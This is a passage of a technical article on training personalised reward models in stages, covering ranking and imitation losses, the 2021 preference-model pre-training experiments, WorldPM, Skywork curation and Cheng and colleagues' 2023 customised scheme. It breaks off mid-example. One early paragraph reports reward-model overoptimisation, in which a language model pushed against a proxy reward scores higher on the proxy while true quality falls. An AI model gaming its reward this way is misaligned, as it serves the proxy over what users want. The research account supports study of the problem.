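# Staged training of personalised reward models: general preferences first, then a user's preferred responses

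## Reward models, general preferences and personal ones

A reward model is a language model with an added output that rates the quality of a response to a prompt as a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between responses because nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The usual reward model learns a single set of preferences from all participants' pooled choices. A personalised reward model scores responses by the preferences of one person or group. Because each person provides few choices, many methods train the model in stages, first on preferences that most people supposedly share, then on a small set from the person or group. Some methods also train the model to reproduce the responses that the person preferred.

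### From text to a score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top one. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In rejection sampling, which lies between the two, developers keep the best-scoring answers and fine-tune the language model on them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that successful uses of rejection sampling draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

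In all these uses, the score stands in for a person's judgment, and selecting strongly for high scores magnifies its errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

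A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA-7B) that represents the text so far. When the model generates text, an output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model has a different output layer, the reward head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce the reward. The model processes text from left to right, so the reward head uses the hidden state at the last token, the only one that covers the whole prompt and response.

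Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, built their reward models this way, using LLaMA-7B as the base model. The design has hardly changed since. *CRISP* (2026), a project on reward models for cultural propriety, adds a randomly initialised linear head to two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trains the head and the whole network together. In the standard recipe described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the reward head replaces the text-generating layer. Cheng and colleagues could keep both layers on the same hidden states, which lets a reward model continue training on next-token prediction while it learns to score.

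### The ranking loss and the next-token loss

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred. To learn from them, the model needs a link between scores and choices, and nearly all reward models take it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the score, divide top and bottom by the first term, and the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. That amounts to driving down the following quantity, the ranking loss, averaged over all pairs:

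−log σ(r_good − r_bad)

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, which gives a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 and a loss of 0.37 (using the natural logarithm). If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. If they were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as those in the example, so a score has meaning only relative to another, and Gao and colleagues had to shift all their reward models to a common zero before comparing them. The gap also determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart, since the strength of the push equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.31 in the example and about 0.05 once the gap reaches 3, so the pairs that the model gets wrong or finds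 close have the most influence on training.

The next-token loss is the one that language models train on from the start. For a preferred response with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, after a prompt x, it is

−Σ log p(y_m | x, y_1 … y_{m−1})

If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61 = 2.41, with most of it coming from the least probable token. Cheng and colleagues also add the same sum over the prompt's tokens. When a reward model trains on this loss for preferred responses, it is usually called imitation loss, and the schemes that use it add it to the ranking loss with a weight.

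A model can learn quite different things from the ranking loss and the next-token loss, and Lambert draws the same contrast between preference training and instruction tuning. The ranking loss compares whole responses. It carries information about what to avoid, but each pair provides only one label, which doesn't show which words made the difference. The next-token loss gives a signal at every token, perhaps a hundred or more per answer, and shows in detail what a preferred answer looks like. However, it doesn't use the rejected answer, so it can't establish that the preferred one is better than anything else. It also bypasses the reward head, so it can affect the scores only through the hidden states that the two output layers share. Only experiments can show whether that effect helps.

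### General, group and individual preferences

Cheng and colleagues use the example question "Which films are the most valuable?" Someone asking this at a film seminar probably wants an analysis of acting, cinematography and music, but in a business meeting the same person may want to hear about commercial value. In either setting, they would object to an answer that invents films or insults them.

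That last objection expresses a general preference, one that developers treat as common to most people. A preference for cinematography or commercial value is a customised preference, which belongs to a group or a setting. Personal preferences belong to individuals and can differ even within the same setting. For example, one critic at a seminar may want ten titles with a line on each, while another wants three titles argued at length.

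The category of general preferences is less clearly defined than it looks, and "general" is best read as a working label for data that developers have decided to pool. Cheng and colleagues define general preferences by "universal human values" and mainly have helpfulness and harmlessness in mind. But Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that a standard dataset of this kind, Anthropic's, combines two sets of comparisons collected under different instructions. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one set, and the response that did not go along with a harmful request in the other. On a dangerous prompt the two instructions favour different responses, and the pooled data does not indicate which one applied.

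A developer who needs more data on what a group likes can ask more of its members, but to learn more about one person's taste, they can ask only that person. A method that works for groups may therefore have far too little data to work for an individual.

### Why one score averages away two users who disagree

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. User A prefers a formal response to a casual one, user B prefers the casual one, and a shared reward model trains on both users' preferences. Half the data raise the formal response's score relative to the casual one's, and half lower it. The average ranking loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, but it is then 0.69, no better than random guessing. The model therefore gives the two responses about the same score,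 and neither user gets what they want.

If four users in five prefer the formal response, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.8, which is a gap of about 1.39. The model then always scores the formal response higher, which is right for four of the users and wrong for the fifth. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as who made the choice. They give the example of an imaginary chatbot that helps school pupils in the United States apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more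 convenient for most customers but seriously harms the pupils who need the money.

They also prove that a single reward fitted to pooled preferences with the ranking loss orders responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score. In the film question, suppose 60% of users rank a critical analysis first, a mixed answer second and a commercial survey last, while the other 40% rank the mixed answer first, the survey second and the analysis last. The analysis beats each rival with probability 0.6, so its count is 0.6. The mixed answer beats the analysis with probability 0.4 and the survey every time, so its count is 0.7. The pooled reward therefore ranks the mixed answer first, although most users prefer the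 analysis. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same tendency for the pooled reward to favour an answer to which no subgroup strongly objects and to rank polarising answers lower.

That rule may be reasonable for a product that has to give everyone the same answer. The complaint matters when answers could differ from user to user but the reward model cannot tell the users apart. To address it, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a spread of possible scores instead of one number. This model can flag a response as divisive, but it cannot predict which side a given user is on without some information from that user.

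### Few comparisons, and the risk of forgetting

A personal reward model usually has very little data from its user. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their judgments of the replies, Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a richer dataset of Reddit post summaries, in which 40 annotators labelled about 3,750 pairs each, but allows only 50 pairs for adapting to a new user, to imitate ordinary conditions. A shared reward model has more data because it can pool everyone's judgments. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to make up for the shortage of personal data by supplementing a user's few labels with a large set of unlabelled responses, for which the method predicts that user's preferences.

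Fifty pairs are far too few to train a reward model that has not already learned general preferences. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their models barely improved on chance, whatever their size. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference. Their models were from the GPT-3 family and had at most 3 billion parameters, so the exact threshold may not apply to current models.

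A newer paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), finds a smoother curve. Its reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. If the language model has enough freedom to change, the improvement in its answers grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The paper also derives a ceiling on this improvement, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of response quality (not the function above) and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. p is a rough measure of how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. If p were 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration, 50 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 0.44 standard deviations, 5,000 would allow 2.19, and 300,000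 would allow 3.58.

The theory treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalise, so training on a choice of one formal answer can raise the scores of other formal answers. Staged training relies on this generalisation. If a first stage on general preferences has already taught the model to recognise tone, detail and accuracy, fifty pairs may be enough to change how it weighs them.

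The standard measure of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. For personalised models, Lee and colleagues score each test pair with the reward function for the user who labelled it. Preference accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3. It is also noisy when a user supplies few test pairs. At a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with the roughly 1,875 test pairs per user that *One Adapts to Any* has on the Reddit data, but nearly 10 points with 25 pairs, which is too large for a three-point gain for one user to mean much.

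In the second stage, the model can lose part of what it learned in the first, because further training on a narrow set changes the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average score on a set of general benchmarks before training minus the average after. For a reward model, the natural counterpart is the drop in preference accuracy on general pairs after the customised stage, so a fall from 70% to 64% is six points of forgetting. Cheng and colleagues saw such falls in all four domains to which they adapted their models.

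The severity of forgetting is hard to predict. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on technical reports, cites earlier findings that forgetting increases as training continues, and that models tend to forget less but also learn less of the new task when only a small number of added weights are updated. It concludes that forgetting has to be measured by running the same general test before and after fine-tuning.

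Even that measurement needs care with personal preferences. A user who likes curt replies disagrees with the majority on many general pairs, so a reward model that correctly learns this user's taste will lose general accuracy. The loss is damage only where the user agrees with the majority, for example on factual accuracy or refusing dangerous requests. Mixing general pairs into the second stage might limit the damage, but Cheng and colleagues note that, for privacy reasons, the team customising a reward model may have no access to the general preference data used to train it.

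## General preference training before a small dataset: the 2021 result and its repetition at larger scale

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested staged training. They wanted reward models to learn more from each careful human judgment, because such judgments are expensive, and were not trying to personalise the models. Between pretraining the language model and fine-tuning on a small target dataset, they added a stage called preference model pre-training, in which the reward model learns from millions of comparisons that people have already made on public websites. This stage is an early version of the general stage in later schemes.

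The experiment tested whether training on general preferences first helps a reward model learn more from a small dataset, and it is still the most detailed study of that question among those that later work builds on. Its target datasets pooled many people's judgments, so it could not show whether a reward model can learn one person's taste.

### Votes from three websites

Askell and colleagues used seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and comparisons from three sources. Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million training pairs. Each answer scored log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, so it can be paired with an unaccepted answer with 2 upvotes, which scores 2. Two unaccepted answers with 6 and 7 upvotes both score 3, so they can't be paired.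 This keeps out near-ties between popular answers.

Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs. The two texts in a pair contain the same post and discussion up to the last comment, and the preferred text is the one whose last comment has more upvotes. The team picked forums that they thought had good discussions, but left out AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with a dataset of moral judgments that they planned to test on. The remaining 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text as the preferred version. Each model made one pass through a mixture of all three sources, about 70% of which came from Stack Exchange.

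The team then fine-tuned the models on seven target datasets, with and without the general stage, and compared accuracy on held-out examples. One dataset contained pairs of article summaries that trained workers had ranked. In another, HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of an event description. The other five cover different kinds of ethical judgment.

With 500 target pairs, the general stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but had no visible effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Askell and colleagues show these gains as curves and describe them in words, but give no summary figure. The pattern is what one would expect if general training supplies knowledge that a model would eventually learn from a larger target dataset, although they add that general training often raised the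 final accuracy too.

Training on votes on programming questions helped a model judge summaries of articles, even though the two kinds of data had little in common. This suggests that the model had learned something broader than programmers' tastes. The model-size threshold may be lower for current models, because a 1-billion-parameter model today has usually been trained on far more text than one from 2021. Even the smallest setting, 500 pairs, was large by the standards of personal data, at ten times the number allowed per user in *One Adapts to Any*.

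### Replacing rankings with good and bad labels

Before the general stage, Askell and colleagues converted their data in a way that looks at first like throwing information away. Take a pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B. Ordinary training would push the score of A above the score of B. The converted data contains two new pairs instead:

- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A".
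- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B".

Both sides of each new pair contain the same text, with a different label in front. To get these pairs right, the model must still recognise that A is a good answer and B a poor one. But no pair compares A with B, so the model learns to tell good answers from bad without learning a fixed ranking of them.

The conversion raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000, though results varied a good deal between target datasets. Some of the team had not expected any gain, since reward models are meant to produce rankings. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings has already learned a detailed ordering, which fine-tuning must first undo wherever it conflicts with the ordering in the target data.

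The conversion also doubles the number of pairs, so one pass over the data involves twice as much training, which might account for part of the gain. The extra training would not explain why the advantage should depend on how well the old ranking matches the new one, which the team then tested with artificial data.

Askell and colleagues also tried keeping the preferred human text in each pair and replacing the other human text with one written by a language model. Training on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag, somewhat better to summaries and unevenly to the ethics datasets. They suspect this is because all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries were written by models, which gave an advantage to a reward model that had learned to detect machine-written text. A gain in transfer can therefore come from a feature that has little to do with preference.

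### The ranking loss and the imitation loss together

The general stage did not use the ranking loss alone. Its total loss was

L_total = λ L_PM + μ L_LM

where L_PM is the ranking loss and L_LM the imitation loss. With λ set to 1, μ is the imitation coefficient, the weight of imitation relative to ranking. The team applied the imitation loss to the whole preferred text, including the prompt. Cheng and colleagues took over this combination in 2023 for their customised reward models.

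Askell and colleagues compared four versions of the general stage to find out what each part contributed. They fine-tuned all four models in the same way, with both coefficients at 1, so any difference must come from the general stage.

| General stage | λ | μ | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Baseline |
| Ranking loss only | 1 | 0 | Better with few target pairs, eventually worse than the baseline |
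| Imitation loss only | 0 | 1 | About the same as the baseline |
| Both losses | 1 | 1 | Consistently better than the baseline and than imitation only |

The published curves are for models trained first on Reddit and then on summaries or HellaSwag, and the team reports the same pattern for its other combinations of data.

The benefit appeared only when the model was trained to rank and to write at the same time. Imitation alone didn't help, so training on more good text doesn't by itself explain the benefit of the combined loss.

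Askell and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why. A model trained only on the ranking loss can lower it by using trivial features, such as text length or the frequency of certain tokens. On a site where longer answers tend to get more votes, length helps predict the ranking, but it may be useless or misleading on the next dataset. Predicting every token of a good answer requires a much richer representation of the text, and they suggest that imitation keeps those richer features available for ranking.

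The paper reports no direct test of this, such as measuring how closely the two models' scores follow length or comparing the models on pairs of equal length. It also reports no results for μ between 0 and 1 or above 1. Equal coefficients don't imply equal influence. If the imitation loss is a sum over tokens, it can easily outweigh the ranking loss, which counts only once per pair. The experiment therefore shows that the combination worked, but not why it worked or which weight is best. Work from 2024 onwards has proposed other reasons why a text loss might help.

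The same paper also reports separate experiments that compared models trained with a ranking loss to models trained only to imitate preferred texts. The imitation models ranked new texts by the average log-probability of their tokens. Models with a ranking loss did far better on summaries, on HellaSwag and on judging which of two situations is more pleasant, where quality is a matter of degree. The two methods did about equally well on questions with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Taste is mostly a matter of degree, so a personal reward model would probably do worse if it relied on imitation alone.

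### An artificial world of 676 symbols

Real datasets differ in too many ways to show whether conflicting rankings cause poor transfer. Askell and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they controlled the conflict. They randomly ranked 676 symbols, one for every ordered pair of capital letters (26 × 26), and used this ranking as the target. Each "text" is one symbol repeated several times, and the preferred text in each pair is the one whose symbol ranks higher.

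For the general stage, the team made four altered copies of the target ranking by swapping symbols at random 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. They made a fifth version by labelling the top half of the target ranking good and the bottom half bad. They trained five models, each on one of these versions and then on pairs from the target ranking. A sixth model skipped the general stage.

The number of swaps gives little idea of how far the rankings disagree, but it is possible to estimate. If each swap exchanges two symbols picked at random, the share of all pairs whose order is reversed comes to roughly the following:

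| Random swaps | Pairs in reversed order |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 160 | 23% |
| 640 | 45% |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs, so the most scrambled version retained only a faint trace of the target.

The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more target pairs the model needed to reach a given accuracy. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, the general stage was worse than none. Since the effect got steadily worse with more swaps, at least the ranking with 640 swaps must be past that point. The good and bad labels worked about as well as the ranking with 40 swaps. Askell and colleagues regard the labels as a compromise, because a closely matching ranking would be better but developers seldom have one, and the labels are safer than a badly wrong ranking.

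If the target ranking is replaced by a user's preferences, the general stage should help when the user mostly shares the majority's order of preference. It could produce a worse reward model than training on the user's pairs alone if the user's order is largely unrelated to the majority's, because some of those pairs would be used to undo what the model has already learned. This loss matters more when the user has supplied only fifty pairs.

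Because the analogy is limited, it is hard to say how many users are at risk. Learning where one symbol belongs reveals almost nothing about the others, so the model has to correct each mistake separately. Text responses share features, however, and a few choices in favour of short answers can lower the scores of thousands of long ones. For the same reason, a user who disagrees with the majority about everything might be an easy case, because reversing the sign of the reward head's weights would turn the general ranking into theirs. The difficult cases are more likely to be users whose preferences depend on distinctions the model did not learn from the general data, or who agree with the majority on some topics and disagree on others without an obvious pattern.

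An average over users can hide harm to some of them. If the general stage raises accuracy by four points for 90% of users and lowers it by ten points for the other 10%, mean accuracy still rises by 2.6 points. Finding the harm would require comparing each user's accuracy with and without the general stage, on enough test pairs to separate a real loss from noise.

### Fifteen million pairs

In the largest repetition, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They chose Stack Exchange after comparing 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 800,000 pairs from one of three websites. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the Stack Exchange model scored 76.7%, against 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. A model trained only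 on Stack Exchange's mathematics section scored 75.0%, so the breadth of topics seems to have mattered less than the way people on the site write and vote.

Wang and colleagues say that they follow the 2021 binary approach, but they describe the ordinary procedure, which takes two replies to the same post, marks the one with more net votes as preferred, and minimises the ranking loss. It uses neither good and bad labels nor an imitation loss. According to the 2021 four-way comparison, this kind of general stage should transfer poorly.

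General preference training transferred fairly well. The team fine-tuned its models separately on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000), starting once from the ordinary language model and once from the model that had been through the general stage. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without and with the general stage, corrected for length and formatting.

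| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by users of Chatbot Arena | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Correct against incorrect code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Well-written but wrong or irrelevant answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

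As in 2021, the gains were usually largest where target data was scarcest. They were also much larger for finding faults than for predicting what people like. On the Chatbot Arena votes, where ordinary users chose between two chatbot answers, the general stage added 1.9 points with the smallest dataset and 0.8 with the largest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it added 1.6 and 0.6 points. The percentages in the paper's summary are relative changes, so the 8.6-point rise on code, from 60.75 to 69.30, appears there as 14%. Safety results improved in some cases and worsened in others.

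Several differences from the comparison published in 2021 might explain why the ranking loss alone succeeded here. The earlier comparison used 1.1 million pairs from Reddit, which was the weakest of the three sources on RMB in the Qwen team's test. *WorldPM* used about fourteen times as many pairs from a better source, and its base models were stronger. No single run separates these factors. Wang and colleagues did not try adding an imitation loss, so it might have improved their results further.

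Their analysis of length gives the 2021 hypothesis some indirect support. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Its scores followed length more closely than the votes themselves did. With more training, accuracy stayed about the same on the first kind of pair and rose slowly on the second, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The dependence on length weakened, especially in larger models. A reward model trained only to rank does seem to learn trivial features first. Training on enough varied data can partly reduce its reliance on them, but a small general dataset may not be enough.

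The most important result for personalisation is that, before any fine-tuning, the effect of scale differed across the team's three kinds of test. On adversarial tests, which contain deliberate errors or well-written answers that miss the point, the loss fell steadily with more data for every size of model. On objective tests in fields such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest model failed to generalise to any. On subjective tests, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size, as the loss levelled off early or rose.

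The subjective tests included the Chatbot Arena votes, expert ratings from HelpSteer2 and labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to style. Their models' preference for long answers weakened during training, while some of the test labels still favoured them. After correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human-labelled sets, but the curves still did not fall with more training data. The team calls this an open question and suspects that forum votes and individual judgments conflict in other, similar ways.

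That suspicion fits the argument about pooled preferences. A larger general stage can make the reward model better at noticing errors, which most users want, but it can't teach the model an individual user's personal preferences. The small gains on Chatbot Arena after fine-tuning don't show how much a larger general stage helps the model learn those preferences later, because all three target datasets pooled many judgments and the smallest was 140 times the size of a fifty-pair personal set.

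### Quantity against curation

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and asked how many were useful. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs, they started from a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked set. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not raise the model's average benchmark score. When the team filtered the pairs first, performance kept improving as they added more. About 290,000 filtered pairs, 1.8% of the early version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

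The filter combined human annotators, language models acting as judges and reward models trained on the pairs checked so far. In a smaller experiment, filtering with language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, which could be chance, while filtering by people added 2.3. Human filtering added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools for checking answers.

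This seems to contradict *WorldPM*, where 15 million forum pairs helped without expert checking, but the labels came from different sources. Most of Skywork's additional pairs had labels that did not originally come from people, whereas every Stack Exchange pair reflects votes by readers who often knew the subject. Wang and colleagues also tried filtering their forum data with an existing reward model. Filtering improved results on every benchmark for Quora but made little difference for Stack Exchange except on the objective tests, perhaps because the site's moderators had already removed much of the poor material. Additional pairs help only if their labels are informative, which the number of pairs does not measure.

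Curation has a drawback for anyone who plans to personalise the model later. Skywork's large-scale filter keeps a pair if its label agrees with a reward model trained on human-checked data and with at least one other automatic judge. The team found that reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back raised the average score of its 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a label corrects it if it was a mistake, but if it recorded an unusual but sincere preference, the model is trained to favour the response that the person rejected. The benchmarks can't distinguish the two cases, because they too record a single accepted answer for each pair. A general stage built this way may make the model more reliable about facts but more rigid about taste.

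Several papers from 2026 look for general training signals that need no annotators. *WildReward* (2026) takes them from real conversations between users and chatbots, and reports that its models with 4 and 8 billion parameters match or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses human-written stories with preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and distinguishes these votes from explicit comparisons by raters. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Fan and colleagues trained a text reward model without any labels, treating the true continuation of a web page as the preferred text and continuations of other pages as the rejected ones.

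That last method resembles the 2021 experiment with human and machine-written texts and has the same possible weakness. Choosing the right continuation teaches a model about relevance and coherence, but it may teach very little about tact or how much detail a reader wants. That could be acceptable in a general stage, even useful, because a model without fixed preferences on those matters would have less to unlearn when it is trained on a user's own pairs.

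### When the general data disagrees with itself

General data also contains conflicts. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a separate 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on each of five common datasets: summaries, answers to web questions, conversations with an open-source assistant, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets. They tested every model on all five. Training on one dataset often lowered accuracy on others, and the harmlessness data moved the scores in a different direction from the rest.

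They describe the score of such a model as a sum,

r(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + r̃(x, y)

where r\* is a reward that all the datasets share and r̃ is a drift specific to the data at hand. The ranking loss sees only the total gap between two responses. If the shared gap is 0.5 and the drift adds 1.5, the loss is the same as with a shared gap of 2 and no drift. Training therefore enlarges both parts, and the model ends up giving extreme scores to responses on which the datasets disagree.

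The effect shows up as poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in its choices on a set of pairs, but right on only 70% of them, has a calibration error of 20 points on that set. Askell and colleagues had found good calibration in all but their smallest model, but they had fine-tuned on a single dataset of summaries and tested on the same kind of pairs. Zeng and colleagues found larger errors with mixed preferences. They also report that, among models from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones handled the conflicting preferences better than the smaller ones. Limited capacity may be one reason small models gained nothing from the general stage in 2021, though the two studies used different data and neither tested that explanation.

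Their remedy changes the weight of each dataset during training. Every batch contains pairs from all the datasets, and the method chooses weights that keep the update to the drift as small as possible. This improved calibration on the preferences the datasets share. The method is a sensible way to prepare a general reward model, but it works against customisation by design, because the drift it suppresses includes the preferences of particular groups.

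By the same analysis, a customised dataset needs its own training stage. When developers simply pool their data, each dataset's weight is its share of the pairs. Fifty pairs from one user, mixed with 100,000 general ones, would have a weight of about 0.0005, so fitting them badly would barely raise the model's average loss. If the model trains on the user's pairs afterwards, they have a weight of 1, but the loss no longer penalises the model for forgetting what it learned from the general pairs.

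## The three-stage scheme of 2023 for customised reward models

Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Tencent AI Lab, trained reward models on customised preferences in a separate stage. They borrowed the training order from preference model pre-training, which Askell and colleagues had tried on pooled judgments but not on the preferences of a particular group. To find out how a reward model could learn such preferences and still judge helpfulness and harmlessness well, they varied the data and losses at each stage. They used public datasets for the general preferences and a simulated dataset for the customised ones.

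### From base model to customised reward model

The procedure starts with a language model that can already predict text. The team used two existing models, each with 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B is a pretrained model from Meta. Alpaca-7B is the same model after further training on 52,000 instructions with answers written by text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.

In the general stage, the team added a reward head to the base model and trained it on fewer than 200,000 general preference pairs, compared with more than 8 million in the 2021 experiment. In the customised stage, they continued training this reward model on pairs from a single domain, such as business, without mixing in any general pairs. Each domain therefore had its own 7-billion-parameter reward model, which is manageable for four domains but would be very expensive for thousands of users.

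Both of these stages use the same form of loss as in 2021, the ranking loss plus μ times the imitation loss. Setting μ to 0 leaves only the ranking loss. The base-model stage has no ranking loss, so the choice of model determines whether imitation is included. Cheng and colleagues treat Alpaca-7B as LLaMA-7B plus imitation, because Alpaca learned to reproduce GPT-3's answers.

| Stage | Without imitation | With imitation | Other comparison |
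|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca-7B | – |
| General stage | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 or 1 | One general dataset, all of them, or no general stage |
| Customised stage | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 or 1 | A separate model for each domain |

The team tested imitation loss in the general stage and in the customised stage, but never in both stages of the same run. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when both stages use it, although that combination did best in 2021. Every customised run with imitation loss started from a reward model that had gone through the general stage with only the ranking loss, so the experiments also can't show whether imitation loss in the customised stage would help a model that had skipped the general stage.

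### The general preference data

The general pairs came from three public datasets. Cheng and colleagues first removed pairs in which the two responses were identical or had the same preference score.

| Dataset | Size | What the judges compared | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 46,000 helpfulness pairs and 45,000 harmlessness pairs | Two responses to a user's query | People |
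| WebGPT | 19,600 pairs | Two model-written answers to a question | People |
| GPT-4-LLM | 52,000 instructions | Answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML | GPT-4 |

Most of the experiments used only Helpful and Harmless for the general stage. This Anthropic dataset has two halves, and the raters got different instructions for each. Other runs used all three datasets, so the two sets of runs differ in the kind of data as well as the amount. The team also trained Alpaca-7B on WebGPT alone and on GPT-4-LLM alone, but reports no customised stage for those models.

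All the judgments in GPT-4-LLM come from GPT-4, which scored the three answers to each instruction for quality. The team then turned the scores into preference pairs. Cheng and colleagues consider these comparisons easier than those in WebGPT, presumably because OPT-IML, an open model from 2022, was much weaker than the other two models that wrote answers. A reward model can do well on this dataset by telling answers by strong models from those by weak ones, which requires little knowledge of what people like.

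The number of GPT-4-LLM pairs is unclear. Three answers can form three pairs, so 52,000 instructions could supply up to 156,000 pairs. Together with the other two datasets, that would exceed the stated total of 200,000. The team either discarded many pairs because their scores were tied or counted each instruction once, however many answers it had.

The team set aside a random 5% of the data for testing on WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM. They measured preference accuracy separately on every dataset. They summarised a model's performance on Helpful and Harmless as the geometric mean of its accuracies on the two halves, which is the square root of their product. A model that scored 80% on one half and 60% on the other would get 69.3%, slightly below the arithmetic mean of 70%.

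### One query, five answers

Collecting customised preferences from real people would have been expensive, so Cheng and colleagues simulated them. They built the Domain-Specific Preference dataset around four domains: Academy, Business, Entertainment, and Literature&Art. They took the queries from the 52,000 Alpaca instructions, selecting 13,000 that needed no accompanying text.

ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) answered each query four times, playing a different role each time. The Academy role was an experienced researcher who speaks rationally and rigorously, the Business role a decisive and passionate corporate manager, the Entertainment role a witty talk-show host, and the Literature&Art role a poet. The instructions for each role included three sample sentences in the right style and a reminder that ChatGPT was no longer an AI model. The team kept the original answer from the Alpaca data as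 a fifth answer and labelled it Normal.

One query asked for a ten-word sentence beginning with "I love". Each of the five answers named something different:

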